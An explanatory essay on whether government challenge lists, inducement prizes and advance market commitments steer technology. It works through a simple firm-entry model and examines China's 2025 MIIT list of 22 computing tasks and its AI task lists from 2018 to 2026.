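# Do government challenge lists, prizes and purchase promises steer technology?

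## How governments pay for results, and what counts as steering

Governments have paid for inventions by result for centuries. In 1714 the British government offered the Longitude Prize for a method of measuring longitude. Since January 2011 a US law, the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, has let every federal agency run prize contests. China's ministries and cities publish lists of technical tasks and invite organisations to take them on. In 2007 a group of donor governments promised to top up the price of a vaccine for poor countries. In each case a public body names a technical target and offers a reward for reaching it, hoping to draw money and skilled people towards the target. It is hard to tell whether the reward caused such a shift, because firms often choose the same targets for their own reasons.

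### Lists, prizes and purchase promises

Economists divide research funding into push and pull. Push funding pays for inputs, as when a grant covers salaries and equipment whether or not the work succeeds. Pull funding pays only for results. Arnesen and Glennerster, in *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change*, explain the attraction of pull by imagining a government that wants to spend $500 million on pilot plants for near-zero-carbon cement. Each applicant knows how far along its research is and has reason to exaggerate, so officials struggle to pick well. If the government pays only for success, firms that privately doubt their chances stay away.

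An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for the first or best team to meet a stated target. The Nobel Prize is not an inducement prize, because it honours work that nobody specified beforehand. Paying the first team to meet the target favours speed. Paying the best entry at a deadline favours quality but makes judging harder, according to Challenge Works (2026), an organisation whose business is running prizes.

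An advance market commitment, or AMC, is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set specification, or to top up its price. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams gives the example of a vaccine for which a poor country pays $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of treatments. In exchange, the maker accepts a cap on the long-run price or licenses the product to other manufacturers.

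A challenge list is a public list of technical tasks, with targets and deadlines, that organisations apply to take on. The Chinese name, *jiebang guashuai*, means roughly "take down the posted notice and take command"; the official English is "open competition mechanism to select the best candidates". Organisations admitted to a task are called shortlisted units, and only some of them are later named winners. One national example is the industry ministry's list of 22 computing tasks, available in English as CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025).

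Many challenge lists pay like grants, although they look like prizes. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法* (2024), the interim rules for the National Key R&D Programme, allow officials to pay before the work, after it or at milestones. 深圳市国防科工办, Shenzhen's office for defence science and industry, approves projects in advance and then pays in stages, up to 30 million yuan per project. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's *关于发布重庆市科技攻关“揭榜挂帅”项目的通知* offers 48 projects worth more than 300 million yuan in total, some funded by the government and some by the firms that posted the problem. A list sets the target and how to choose who works on it, but payment terms vary between lists.

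| Tool | Who sets the target | Who carries the risk of failure | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Mostly the researcher, within a field the funder chooses | The funder | Before or during the work |
| Procurement contract | The government, as buyer | Buyer and supplier, as the contract divides it | On a schedule or on delivery |
| Challenge list | The ministry, city or firm that posts the task | Depends on the payment terms | Before, after or at milestones |
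| Inducement prize | The sponsor | The entrant | After an entry passes the test |
| AMC | The sponsor, with buyers having a say through their orders | The firm, including the risk that nobody buys | With each unit sold |

Ordinary procurement suits work that is predictable enough for a supplier to quote a price. When a government wants to buy something that nobody has invented yet, the distinction between procurement and prizes becomes less clear. Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, find that a buyer who cannot observe research effort does best to reward the inventor mainly by favouring them for the follow-on contract, with a cash prize as a supplement.

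### What "effective" can mean

Someone who calls one of these programmes effective may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest test of steering is whether somebody met the target. The evidence is the acceptance test, which decides whether an entry has met the target, and a record of who ran it and under what conditions. Targets are often met. Williams notes that sponsors had awarded all but a handful of about 200 prizes compiled by the consultancy McKinsey. She does not count this as proof that prizes work, since a sponsor may well choose a target that firms are already approaching. Her example is the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at under $10,000 each. Several firms were investing in better sequencing before the sponsors announced the prize.

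Additionality is a harder standard, met only when the work happened because of the programme and would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe the world without the programme, so researchers compare its results with similar technologies that carried no prize, applicants who narrowly missed selection, or a comparison group chosen at random. Williams describes a randomised experiment in which Boudreau and Lakhani had more than 500 programmers work for ten days on an algorithm problem from NASA. Offering some groups a $1,000 cash prize nearly doubled their performance. The comparison is clean, but a ten-day coding task is very different from an industrial research programme. On a much larger scale, Nicholas studied Japan between the 1880s and 1911, when organisers awarded 1.2 million mostly non-cash prizes, and found that prizes raised patenting by around 30 percent. However, patents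 are only a proxy for invention, and the setting is remote from today's programmes.

Additionality also comes in degrees. A programme may bring a technology forward by some years, or produce a better version of it, without being the reason it exists. Even in well-studied cases, it is unclear how much the programme added. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) write in *Advance Market Commitments* that "we lack a valid counterfactual" for the vaccine promise they helped design. Challenge Works, which has an interest in showing that prizes work, describes the causal evidence on them as still emerging.

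A prize can increase work on its target by drawing engineers away from other projects. That would disappoint a government that wants more innovation overall, but it is the aim of one that wants to steer, provided the abandoned projects mattered less. Evidence of steering therefore needs to show both a rise in work on the target and what entrants stopped doing, using records of staff time, budgets or patents in neighbouring fields. Counting entries covers only the first. If total spending in the field rose because outsiders brought in new money, the programme may have added effort without redirecting anyone already there.

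Judging whether the programme was worth its cost requires a separate calculation. The cost includes the payout, administration, the spending of teams that lost, and the value of displaced projects. The benefit is the value of the extra or earlier results, which depends on whether the sponsor wanted a demonstration that something is possible or a product in wide use. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have typically paid for demonstrations. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, evaluate a $10 million prize for a highly efficient car and treat objectives, design and performance as separate dimensions.

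### When a reward changes a firm's decision

A small model shows why the same reward can buy a great deal or nothing. A firm is considering a project that costs c and succeeds with probability p. Success brings the government's reward, V, and also a private value b, meaning whatever the result is worth to the firm without the government: sales, licences, reputation. The same people and money would earn r on the firm's next-best project. The firm enters if

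p(V + b) − c > r

which rearranges to V > (c + r)/p − b. Take p = 0.3, c = 20 and r = 15, with all sums in millions of dollars. Then (c + r)/p is 35/0.3, or 116.7, and the reward and the private value together have to exceed that figure before the firm will move.

Suppose b = 100. The firm stays out unless the reward is above 16.7, so a prize of 20 brings it in. Now suppose b = 150. Without any reward, the project is worth 0.3 × 150 − 20 = 25 to the firm, which is more than the 15 available elsewhere. The firm would enter anyway, so a prize of 20 doesn't change its decision. In both cases, an observer sees the same firm enter, with the same 30 percent chance of meeting the target and the same prize if it does. To tell which prize worked, the observer would need to know b or have a comparison group that stands in for it.

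With b = 20, as for a safety tool with few buyers, the reward must exceed 96.7, so the government has to supply most of the incentive. Small rewards change decisions mainly where the market was already close to acting, and additionality is hardest to show there. Where the market is far from acting, a reward must be large to work, but its effect is easier to establish.

The reward needed depends as much on r, what the next-best project would earn, as on the cost. If a boom doubles r from 15 to 30, the reward needed in the safety-tool case rises from 96.7 to 146.7. For an AI developer, r includes what the same engineers and compute (chips, data centres and machine time) would earn on commercial models. A prize that looked generous when the sponsor designed it can therefore fall below the reward needed before anyone enters.

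This model also gives reason to doubt a popular measure of success, the ratio of private spending to prize money. Teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, Challenge Works reports. We would expect such a high ratio if b were large, in which case some of those teams might have gone ahead without the prize. Kay's study of the contest, which Challenge Works summarises, found that it mostly sped up research already under way. A smaller contest for lunar landers set off new work in a niche with no active development. However, a famous prize may itself raise b, because winning brings publicity and credibility, so V and b are less separate in practice than in the formula.

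An upfront grant of 29 persuades the safety-tool firm to act just as well as a prize of 96.7, and the expected cost is the same, since 0.3 × 96.7 = 29. The two tools no longer cost the same when firms differ in ways that officials cannot see. If a second firm has the same costs and the same b of 20 but only a 10 percent chance of success, a grant of just over 33 attracts both firms, and an official who picks between them at random pays about 165 per success on average. A prize of 97 attracts only the stronger firm and costs 97 per success.

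If the government wants both firms to try, grants become cheaper than a prize. The weaker firm needs a prize above 330, and paying that much to every successful entrant would cost an expected 132, compared with 66 for two grants. Arnesen and Glennerster apply this logic to COVID-19 vaccines. Each day of the pandemic cost so much that planners wanted even unlikely candidates pursued. For that reason, Athey and colleagues advised against an AMC and recommended that governments pay for manufacturing capacity instead.

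In a preliminary draft, *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, Sayed and Snyder (2026) model how to fund firms whose costs and chances of success are known only to the firms themselves. The cheapest scheme almost always includes some pull funding, and often some push funding as well. If a funder must choose only one, push is cheaper when there are few firms or the funder needs a high probability of success, and pull is cheaper in the opposite conditions. They acknowledge that their model leaves out firms and university labs that lack the cash to cover their costs while they wait for a prize.

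The model also gives a test of value for money. Let S be the value of a success to society, including b. The project costs 20 and displaces another worth 15, so it is worth doing if 0.3 × S exceeds 35, or S exceeds 116.7. A government that knew S could set V = S − b, and the firm would then enter exactly when the project was worth doing. But governments seldom know S, and r counts only what the displaced project would have earned the firm, not any benefit to others.

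### Why the target needs a good test

All these calculations assume that success is a single event that everyone recognises. A prize for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Williams mentions, comes close to that. In much basic research, nobody can describe the discovery in advance, so most economists in this field leave it to grants. Products fall between these two cases, and sponsors can go wrong by specifying too little or too much.

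Arnesen and Glennerster again use cement to illustrate the first error. A sponsor sets limits on embodied carbon and price and a minimum level of performance. A team meets all of them with a cement that sets so slowly that builders will not use it, but the sponsor must still pay. Adding a maximum setting time would prevent this, but might exclude a far cleaner cement that sets slightly too late. In a well-known example of the second error, nobody ever claimed the $1 million that the Rockefeller Foundation offered in 1994 for a cheap test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents, use non-invasive samples and give immediate results that a health worker with primary schooling and two hours' training could read.

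A poor measure changes what entrants build, as well as letting bad entries through. Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, in *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, start from the fact that a sponsor can measure and contract on only some features of an invention. Under a pure cash prize, effort on the other features earns entrants nothing, so they have reason to neglect them. The paper proposes letting winners keep their patents, so that the market rewards the features the prize leaves out.

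Another remedy is to make payment depend on sales. In 1992 a group of US electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification and won in 1993, but most of the money depended on it selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and the utilities kept the prize money. The programme failed to spread the technology, but it avoided paying for a refrigerator that people did not want. An AMC includes a similar market test because it pays the subsidy only when a unit is sold.

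Both remedies depend on customers who want the product and can judge it. The safety tool with b = 20 has few such customers, so patents add little and a tool that works may fail a sales condition. The sponsor then has to rely on a technical test run by someone other than the entrant. The Chinese ministry's rules, for example, provide for third-party testing and trials in real use. Relying on the test gives firms a reason to influence its wording. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms may lobby to fit a specification to their own approach and keep rivals' out, and that firms with a product close to market have the strongest incentive to get involved. By the arithmetic above, those firms are also the most likely to have gone ahead without the money.

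## China's 2025 list of 22 computing tasks

China's industry ministry wrote its 2025 list of computing tasks for organisations that already had a product to show. The idea behind such lists was originally more open. In April 2016 Xi Jinping, China's leader, suggested in a speech on internet policy that officials post the core technologies the country needed and let anyone with the skill take one on, whatever their background. He raised the idea again in early 2020 in connection with Covid-19. That October the Fifth Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, included the approach, known as *jiebang guashuai*, in its proposals for the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan.

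Supporters of the method wanted to change how officials funded research in China, which was to examine applicants' credentials closely and pay much less attention to results. Teams would face few formal entry conditions but would sign a pledge, known as a "military order", and the eventual users of the technology would judge the outcome. The Ministry of Science and Technology tried this in 2021 with 40 projects and about 2 billion yuan, an average of 50 million yuan each.

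The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has run challenge lists for AI since 2018 and now runs several lists at once. In January 2025, it posted 58 tasks in quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen (工信部, *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2025). The computing list followed a month later. By August 2026, when Guangdong's industry department invited applications (广东省工业和信息化厅, 2026), seven central departments were running a joint round with 24 topics.

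### How the ministry runs the list

MIIT signed the notice for the computing list on 18 February 2025 and published it two days later. CSET translated the notice and the application forms, which are just as important.

Any company or public institution, a category that includes most universities and research institutes, could apply if it was registered in mainland China and had its own legal identity. The form has a box for foreign-funded firms. Individuals could not apply. Each organisation could apply for up to three projects, and a consortium could have one leader and four partners. Applications closed on 15 March, 23 days after publication. In that time an applicant had to write a plan with milestones and attach proof of its patents, its awards and its product's current performance, such as third-party test results. It also had to own the intellectual property in the product. Even a capable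 team would have struggled to meet those terms without an existing product.

Applicants then needed a sponsor, either a provincial authority or one of the large state firms under central control. Each sponsor could put forward at most three projects per task and 20 in all, and had to rank them. A province with three strong projects for each of the 22 tasks would therefore have to drop 46 of its 66. Even so, if all 31 mainland provinces filled one quota each, the ministry would receive 620 projects, plus those from the state firms. 工信部's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), its notice for an AI list that November, raised the usual limit to 50 per province.

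Provinces added their own filters, mostly in notices with the same title as the ministry's, *关于组织开展算力强基揭榜行动的通知*. Guangdong's industry department and communications administration (2025) each took 11 of the 22 tasks and required projects to have a strong connection to the province's own computing industry. In Jiangsu, city bureaus picked projects before provincial officials saw them. Chongqing's economy and informatisation commission (2025) promised expert review but issued its call on 3 March, which left local firms 12 days to apply. Local officials may well know which firms can deliver, but they also have a reason to favour projects tied to local industry.

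MIIT chooses the shortlisted units from these nominations, and the notice sets no limit on their number. Applicants sign a commitment letter, which is much softer than a military order. They accept full legal responsibility for the truth of their documents, their ownership of the product and their compliance with secrecy rules, but for the research itself they promise only to "strive to achieve substantive progress by the end of 2026". The letter sets no penalty for missing a target.

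The targets are set for 2026, but shortlisted units have up to two years from the day MIIT announces the shortlist. Sponsors had until 31 March 2025 to confirm their nominations, so the two years cannot run out before the end of March 2027. A unit can therefore miss its target date and still finish within the rules.

MIIT then commissions outside testers and picks winners on merit, normally no more than three per task, or 66 in all. Elsewhere in the same document, CSET's translators render *jiebang guashuai* as "winner-takes-all open competition" and explain it as a contest for a cash award, but this list allows several winners per task and offers no cash award.

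The notice doesn't identify who will run the tests. Applicants use the form to define their own performance indicators and propose test scenarios and evaluation methods. This is reasonable because they know their products best. But two firms working on the same task may propose tests whose results can't be compared, and each has reason to propose one that suits its product. Whether this matters depends on how far the testers depart from the proposals and how specific the ministry's targets are.

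### Four tasks and their targets

Twenty-one of the 22 tasks have targets. Of these, five concern computing, two storage, four networks, three applications, five energy and carbon, and two security and reliability. The four below cover AI training, AI use, chips and cooling.

| Task | What it is | Main targets for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Training and inference platform | Software that trains and runs trillion-parameter AI models on chips of several kinds | On clusters of over 10,000 chips: 30 days of stable training and 95% effective training time. Training 30% and inference 50% more efficient than "current mainstream levels". Ten industry users |
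| 5. Inference acceleration | Methods for answering users' requests faster on large clusters with mixed chips | 500% more goodput, 100% more requests handled, 100% better time to first token, 50% better use of chips |
| 8. Data processing unit (DPU) | A chip that takes over network, storage and security work from a server's main processor | 400 gigabits per second, with a one-way delay of at most 30 microseconds |
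| 17. Liquid-cooled racks | Cabinets of servers that shed all their heat into liquid | Power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.15, at least 30 kW per AI rack, 500 nodes in use |

Chinese documents call the clusters in task 2 "ten-thousand-card" clusters, a card being a board with one AI chip. Hardware fails often at that scale. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would stop about 142 times in 30 days. An effective training time of 95 percent over that period leaves 36 hours for everything else. That gives the platform about 15 minutes per failure to find the fault, work around it, reload the last saved copy of the model and redo the lost work.

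The ministry doesn't define "30 days of stable training." It probably means that the run recovers from failures without much human help, since it can't sensibly mean 30 days without a failure. The efficiency targets are even less precise, because the "current mainstream" could refer to any of several chips and models, and how hard a 30 percent gain is depends on which ones the tester chooses.

Task 5 has the same problem in a worse form. Goodput is the useful output of a cluster, which engineers usually measure as the number of requests it answers within a promised time. A 500 percent increase means six times as much. Suppose a cluster answers 1,000 requests a second but only 100 of them on time. If engineers shorten the queues so that 600 arrive on time, goodput has risen sixfold although the chips do no more work in total. That may be why the ministry asks for a sixfold rise in goodput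 and only a doubling of requests handled. It also means that an applicant can reach 500 percent by choosing a strict time limit that the old system nearly always missed. The ministry gives no baseline, time limit or model for this task. (Nor can a "100 percent improvement" in time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, be literal, since the wait would then be zero. Halving it is the natural reading.)

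The guide to the November 2025 AI list, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, has a similar but better-worded task for 2027, with absolute targets: a first response within 200 milliseconds, 80 percent use of the chips' cores and 99.9 percent reliability. A tester still has to choose a model and a load, but doesn't need to know what the applicant's old system could do.

The DPU task is much easier to check, because a laboratory can use a traffic generator to measure whether the chip carries 400 gigabits a second with a delay under 30 microseconds. However, the ministry doesn't specify the size of the data packets, which affects how demanding the test is. The chip has to make decisions about every packet, and Ethernet at that speed carries about 595 million of the smallest standard packets per second or about 33 million of the largest. A test with the largest packets therefore gives the chip about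 one-eighteenth as many packets to handle.

Task 17 depends on PUE, the ratio of all the energy a data centre uses to the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.15, a centre uses 15 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 that reach the computers. China's average was 1.42 in June 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). But the ministry specifies "cooling PUE", and if that counts only the energy for cooling and leaves out losses in the power supply, the target is easier to meet than a PUE of 1.15 for a whole building. The power target also looks low. CSET's English translation gives 30 kW "per server", but the Chinese terms mean a cabinet. According to 陶's trade-press article *曙光液冷“全家桶”亮相WAIC* (2026), air cooling reaches its limit at 15 to 20 kW per cabinet, and one current Nvidia AI system draws 130 to 140 kW. A 30 kW cabinet is therefore above the air-cooling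 limit but far below the Nvidia system's power draw.

The numbers in all four tasks are less precise than they look. Only the DPU has a target that two independent testers would probably apply in nearly the same way.

### The open category and the meaning of "security"

Task 22 sets no target. It invites any other computing technology, product or platform that is advanced, mature and likely to succeed in industry. This lets the ministry hear about things it didn't think of, but the maturity requirement excludes early research. Testers also have no published standard for comparing entries.

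The two tasks under "security and reliability" are about keeping data centres running and have little to do with the security of AI. The Chinese word used, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. One task is for maintenance robots that complete at least 95 percent of their inspection rounds, recognise equipment with 97 percent accuracy and catch at least 90 percent of environmental problems. The other is for a monitoring platform that connects cameras, alarms and robots across more than ten centres, with alerts that are right more than 98 percent of the time.

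Some other tasks include ordinary cybersecurity. Task 4 calls for a packaged system for training and running models. The system must encrypt the models and resist data leaks and "instruction attacks", in which someone feeds a model text that makes it disobey its operator. Task 6, on storage, includes protection against ransomware. None of the 22 tasks includes testing whether a model is safe.

Task 16, in the carbon section, is the closest to AI verification. It asks for a platform that measures the emissions of each workload across all of a company's data centres, on a scale of tens of millions of processor cores. The platform has to record where each job ran and how much energy it used, and an inspector checking how much compute a training run consumed would want much the same record. However, the ministry asks for a company's own accounts, with no protection against the company falsifying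 them.

### Who pays

CSET introduces the notice as an invitation to apply for subsidies and other support, but the notice contains no cash prize or sum of money. MIIT says it will "coordinate and leverage various resources" for shortlisted units and winners, and promote the best results. It also encourages sponsors to support the projects they nominate with policy, funding and resources.

Provinces repeated this language. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (2025) said it would increase its support for nominated projects in all three respects, and Guangdong encouraged its cities to do so. Chongqing did not mention money in its call. No province appears to have published a subsidy amount for this campaign, though some local money may reach the projects through other programmes.

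Chinese governments do sometimes publish amounts. Zhejiang province's research list for 2023, *2023年度“尖兵”“领雁”研发攻关计划第二批项目榜单* (2022), has a column for the maximum subsidy. The maximum was 7 million yuan over three years for a quantum computer operating system, and 6 to 8 million for the other AI and computing projects near it on the list. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a 2023 AI contest in Anhui whose winners could in some cases get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province.

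The computing list names no sum, so an applicant can't work out what winning is worth. A winner gets official recognition, which may help it sell to state firms, and perhaps some local money. Suppose all this is worth $2 million to a firm with the costs used earlier, which goes ahead only if the reward and the private value of success together exceed $116.7 million. Firms with a private value above $116.7 million would go ahead anyway, and those below $114.7 million would stay out, so the list changes the decision only of firms in between. A firm that needs the government's money to go ahead has no definite sum to borrow against, while a firm already building the product risks only the time it takes to fill in the form.

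Recognition could be worth far more than that if China's state-owned telecom operators and power companies, which buy a great deal of computing equipment, treat a place on the shortlist as a reason to buy. The campaign would then work a little like an unwritten purchase promise, but there is no public evidence on whether this happens.

### The shortlist and results so far

In August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister at MIIT, promised to push the campaign forward, 环球网 reported. The clearest sign of progress came on 21 October 2026, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, launched a joint plan for the storage tasks, according to Jiemian News (2026) in *中国信通院组织发起“算力强基揭榜行动”存力方向领雁计划*. Its partners include China Telecom, China Mobile and an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

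The plan has three stages. First, shortlisted firms improve their technical designs and fill gaps in storage for AI, so MIIT has chosen a shortlist, at least for storage. The second stage is prototypes and trials at real sites, and the third is wider use, with common standards and tests. But ten weeks before the end of 2026, the joint plan was only at the design stage, and the year's targets are demanding. Task 6 calls for a system that combines solid-state drives, hard disks and optical discs, installed in at least 20 business systems, with 10 petabytes of data moved from four eastern regions to storage in the west. Individual firms may be well ahead of the joint plan. If they aren't, the storage targets will slip into 2027.

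As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public list of the shortlisted units and no published test result for any of the 22 tasks. The missing results prove little, since the two years haven't run out. The missing names are harder to excuse, because the notice promises an announcement and Chinese officials have published such lists for other programmes. The *2024年度智能制造系统解决方案“揭榜挂帅”项目名单*, a list of smart-manufacturing projects, names each firm, its sponsor and its targets. Two Beijing companies, for example, undertook to cut the coal needed per tonne of cement clinker by 3 percent. Without a similar list for the computing tasks, outside researchers can't yet look up what each company was making before it applied.

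The notice lists CAICT as the campaign's technical support unit, and CAICT now helps shortlisted firms develop their storage designs. If MIIT also hired it to test those designs, CAICT would be judging work it had helped to shape. The ministry has promised third-party testers, and it could easily settle whether CAICT is one of them by naming them.

### What firms were already doing

Companies were working on at least three of the four tasks described above before the ministry posted them, or had strong reasons of their own to do so. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described a system for training models on more than 10,000 chips in early 2024, a year before the list. By July 2026 the server maker Sugon was exhibiting a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards at a Shanghai trade show (杨 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). The exhibit shows that firms needed no official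 list to build at that scale, but it doesn't settle task 2, because a cluster's size doesn't show that it can train for 30 days with 95 percent effective time.

Nvidia had a 400-gigabit DPU in production by 2023, so task 8 was for Chinese firms to match a product that customers could already buy from abroad. At least one, Yusur, was already working on this. 爱集微's *构建高性能云算力底座 中科驭数五大核心解决方案加速DPU应用落地*, an undated trade article that seems to be older than the list, describes three generations of Yusur's DPU. The list didn't start the work, though it may have mattered for speed or for compatibility with Chinese processors.

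Liquid cooling has the best figures. The Chinese market for liquid-cooled data centres grew by 45 percent in 2025, to 16 billion yuan, according to *算力火爆带热液冷赛道* (*Economic Daily*, 2026). The newspaper attributes the growth to hotter chips, a need to save space and rules on energy use. Six ministries had already required in 2022 that new large data centres get below a PUE of 1.3 by 2025, and Guizhou province set a limit of 1.2. One centre there now runs 216 spray-cooled racks of 12 to 24 kW at a PUE below 1.1. More than 20 listed companies entered the liquid-cooling business in 2026, even as margins fell. An energy limit on every new large data centre, together with chips that air can't cool, gives a firm far more reason to act than an award with no stated value for three winners.

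The ministry has other policies with similar aims. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (吴 and 钟, 2026, *上市公司踊跃投身算力基建赛道*). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. China had 788 exaflops in June 2025. In November 2026 officials named the first members of a national scheme to connect computing centres across industries, choosing 38 consortia from 245 applicants (朱 and 李, 2026, *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布*). That scheme overlaps with several of the 22 tasks, including the ones on sharing compute between regions. If those targets are met, it will be very hard to tell whether the list, the scheme, the plan or ordinary demand was responsible.

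The case for the list is stronger on compatibility. A chip maker gains little from software that lets its customers move to a rival's chips, so the market may undersupply such software. Task 2 requires a single programming interface across several kinds of hardware. Task 4 requires support for chips with at least three different instruction sets, and task 12 requires support for more than three types of chip. These are the tasks where a public target could most plausibly get firms to do work they would otherwise have put off.

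The ministry did not apply this consistently. In liquid cooling, makers use connectors that don't fit each other's equipment, and *Economic Daily* reports that buyers often wait more than half a year before a new system runs. Task 17 asks for connections that engage automatically inside a rack, but it doesn't ask for parts that work with other makers' parts. A separate national standard, which takes effect on 1 February 2027, recommends that quick connectors of the same specification be interchangeable between manufacturers.

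## China's AI task lists from 2018 to 2026 and their safety tasks

MIIT's computing list has no tasks on model safety, so any steering towards safety has to come from its separate AI lists. The ministry published AI lists in 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and four of the 24 topics in a joint round in July 2026 were on AI. Safety accounted for only one of 12 general AI tasks in 2023 and three of 53 tasks in 2025.

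### From "narrowing the gap" to numbers

The work plan for the 2018 list put two national AI plans into practice, one of them the State Council's plan of 2017. MIIT wanted to find organisations with strong technology and build them into the "main force" of the Chinese AI industry, so it was choosing firms as well as technologies. Some of its targets for 2020 were untestable. In the task on connected cars, for example, driving chips had to "narrow the gap" with advanced foreign ones, but the ministry didn't say by how much or from what starting point.

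Its guide to the next list, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, was much more precise. By 2023 a training chip had to perform 128 trillion calculations a second (128 TFLOPS) in half precision and draw no more than 400 watts. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, and engineers commonly use it to compare the speed of training chips.

In 2023 MIIT posted 52 tasks in four fields: the metaverse, brain-computer interfaces, humanoid robots and general AI (*关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*). Some of the 19 robot tasks are very easy to test. One is for a motor driver that weighs under 210 grams, delivers 6 kilowatts and is at least 95 percent efficient. Another is for control software that lets a robot walk at 4 km/h and run at 9 km/h on flat ground. The 12 general AI tasks are much vaguer. A language model had to reach "world advanced level" in Chinese and English and do very well on more than 30 unnamed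 benchmarks.

That round normally limited each task to five shortlisted units and three winners, or 60 and 36 for general AI. With a full shortlist and three winners, a shortlisted unit had a 60 percent chance of winning, so most of the competition took place before any work began. The notice for the November 2025 list sets neither limit. It gives six provinces and cities that offered to support the projects, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, 20 nominations on top of the usual 50. This is one of the few cases in which the ministry rewards local governments for contributing.

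### What the ministry wants by 2027

The guide to the November 2025 list has 53 named tasks. Fifteen cover the foundations of AI (chips, data, models and development tools), 12 cover its use in manufacturing and telecoms, and 19 cover products, equipment and industrial software. Four, including the safety tasks, come under "common basic support". The other three are for people with disabilities, one of which is a large Braille display. Task 54 is an open category like the one in the computing list.

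Roughly two-thirds of the named tasks include real use in their targets, but the amount required varies widely. A steelmaking model must answer 85 percent of industry questions correctly and be used by three companies. A smart phone, watch or pair of glasses needs shipments of more than ten million units, which only an established manufacturer is likely to reach within two years.

#### Chips: catching up with a moving target

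The first task is a chip for training large models. It must reach at least 90 percent of the half-precision speed of "internationally advanced training chips". The table compares the ministry's three chip targets with the fastest Nvidia training chip on sale when it set them, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| List | Target date | Half-precision target | Nvidia's chip at the time | Target as a share of Nvidia's speed |
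|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2023 | 128 TFLOPS | A100, 312 TFLOPS | 41% |
| 2023 | 2025 | 500 TFLOPS | H100, 989 TFLOPS | 51% |
| 2025 | 2027 | 90% of advanced foreign chips | B200, about 2,250 TFLOPS | 90%, or about 2,025 TFLOPS |

All three are catch-up targets, and the 2021 one was lower than what Huawei had already reached in 2019 with the Ascend 910, a 256-TFLOPS chip. But in 2020 US export rules cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factory that made the Ascend 910, so a slower chip that China could make itself would still have been valuable. The ministry didn't specify where the 2021 chip should be made, but the 2025 task addresses this by calling for breakthroughs along the whole chain of design, manufacturing and packaging.

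The 2025 target's wording lets the tester choose which advanced foreign chip to compare against. A chip needs 890 TFLOPS if the comparison is with the H100, more than twice that if it is with the B200, and more still if it is with the best chip of 2027. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it was already supplying in 2025, runs at about 800 TFLOPS, or 81 percent of the H100's speed and 36 percent of the B200's. So when the ministry posted the target, Huawei was already close to meeting it if the tester used the H100, but very far from it if the tester used the B200.

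Half precision is also becoming a less useful measure, because developers increasingly train models with 8-bit numbers. The ministry asks for support for such formats but sets no speed for them. In September 2025, Huawei announced a chip planned for 2026 with 1,000 TFLOPS in 8-bit formats, about half the H100's speed. To make up for slower chips, Huawei wires more of them together, 384 in one of its systems. The 90 percent target applies to a single chip, so it doesn't count this gain, though customers buy whole systems.

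#### Clusters, reasoning and robots: level with the frontier or past it

The ministry's targets for clusters grew even faster than its targets for chips. In 2023 it asked for a cluster of at least 1,024 cards with more than 500,000 TFLOPS in total, almost exactly the combined performance of 1,024 of the chips requested in the same list. The software had to resume training within minutes of a failure. Task 5 of the November 2025 list is to develop an operating system that can run 100,000 cards of different makes as one cluster. By 2027 it has to work with at least five kinds of chip, keep average use of the cluster above 95 percent, recover from failures within seconds and train effectively for at least 99 percent of each week.

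The reliability requirement puts this task past the frontier. Size alone doesn't, because US companies were already running clusters of 100,000 chips of one make. Meta reported a little over 90 percent effective training time for Llama 3 on a much smaller cluster. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about 330 times a week. An effective time of 99 percent leaves 101 minutes a week for all interruptions, or about 18 seconds per failure. The operating system would have to stay within that limit while splitting a single training run between chips from different makers, which run at different speeds.

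However, the 100,000 cards appear only in the task description, and the target sets no minimum cluster size. On 1,000 cards, the same failure rate gives about three stops a week, and the 99 percent requirement then allows half an hour for each. A tester could therefore follow the target exactly and pass a system that would fail badly at the scale the ministry wants. Sugon's 100,000-card exhibit in July 2026 shows that Chinese firms can build at this size, which makes a full-scale test more realistic than it would have been in 2025.

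Task 9 calls for a complex-reasoning model that reaches expert level in areas such as mathematical proof and science and ranks among the best in the world on specialist tests. This target was close to the state of the art when MIIT posted it. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A firm could probably have met much of the target with work it already had under way.

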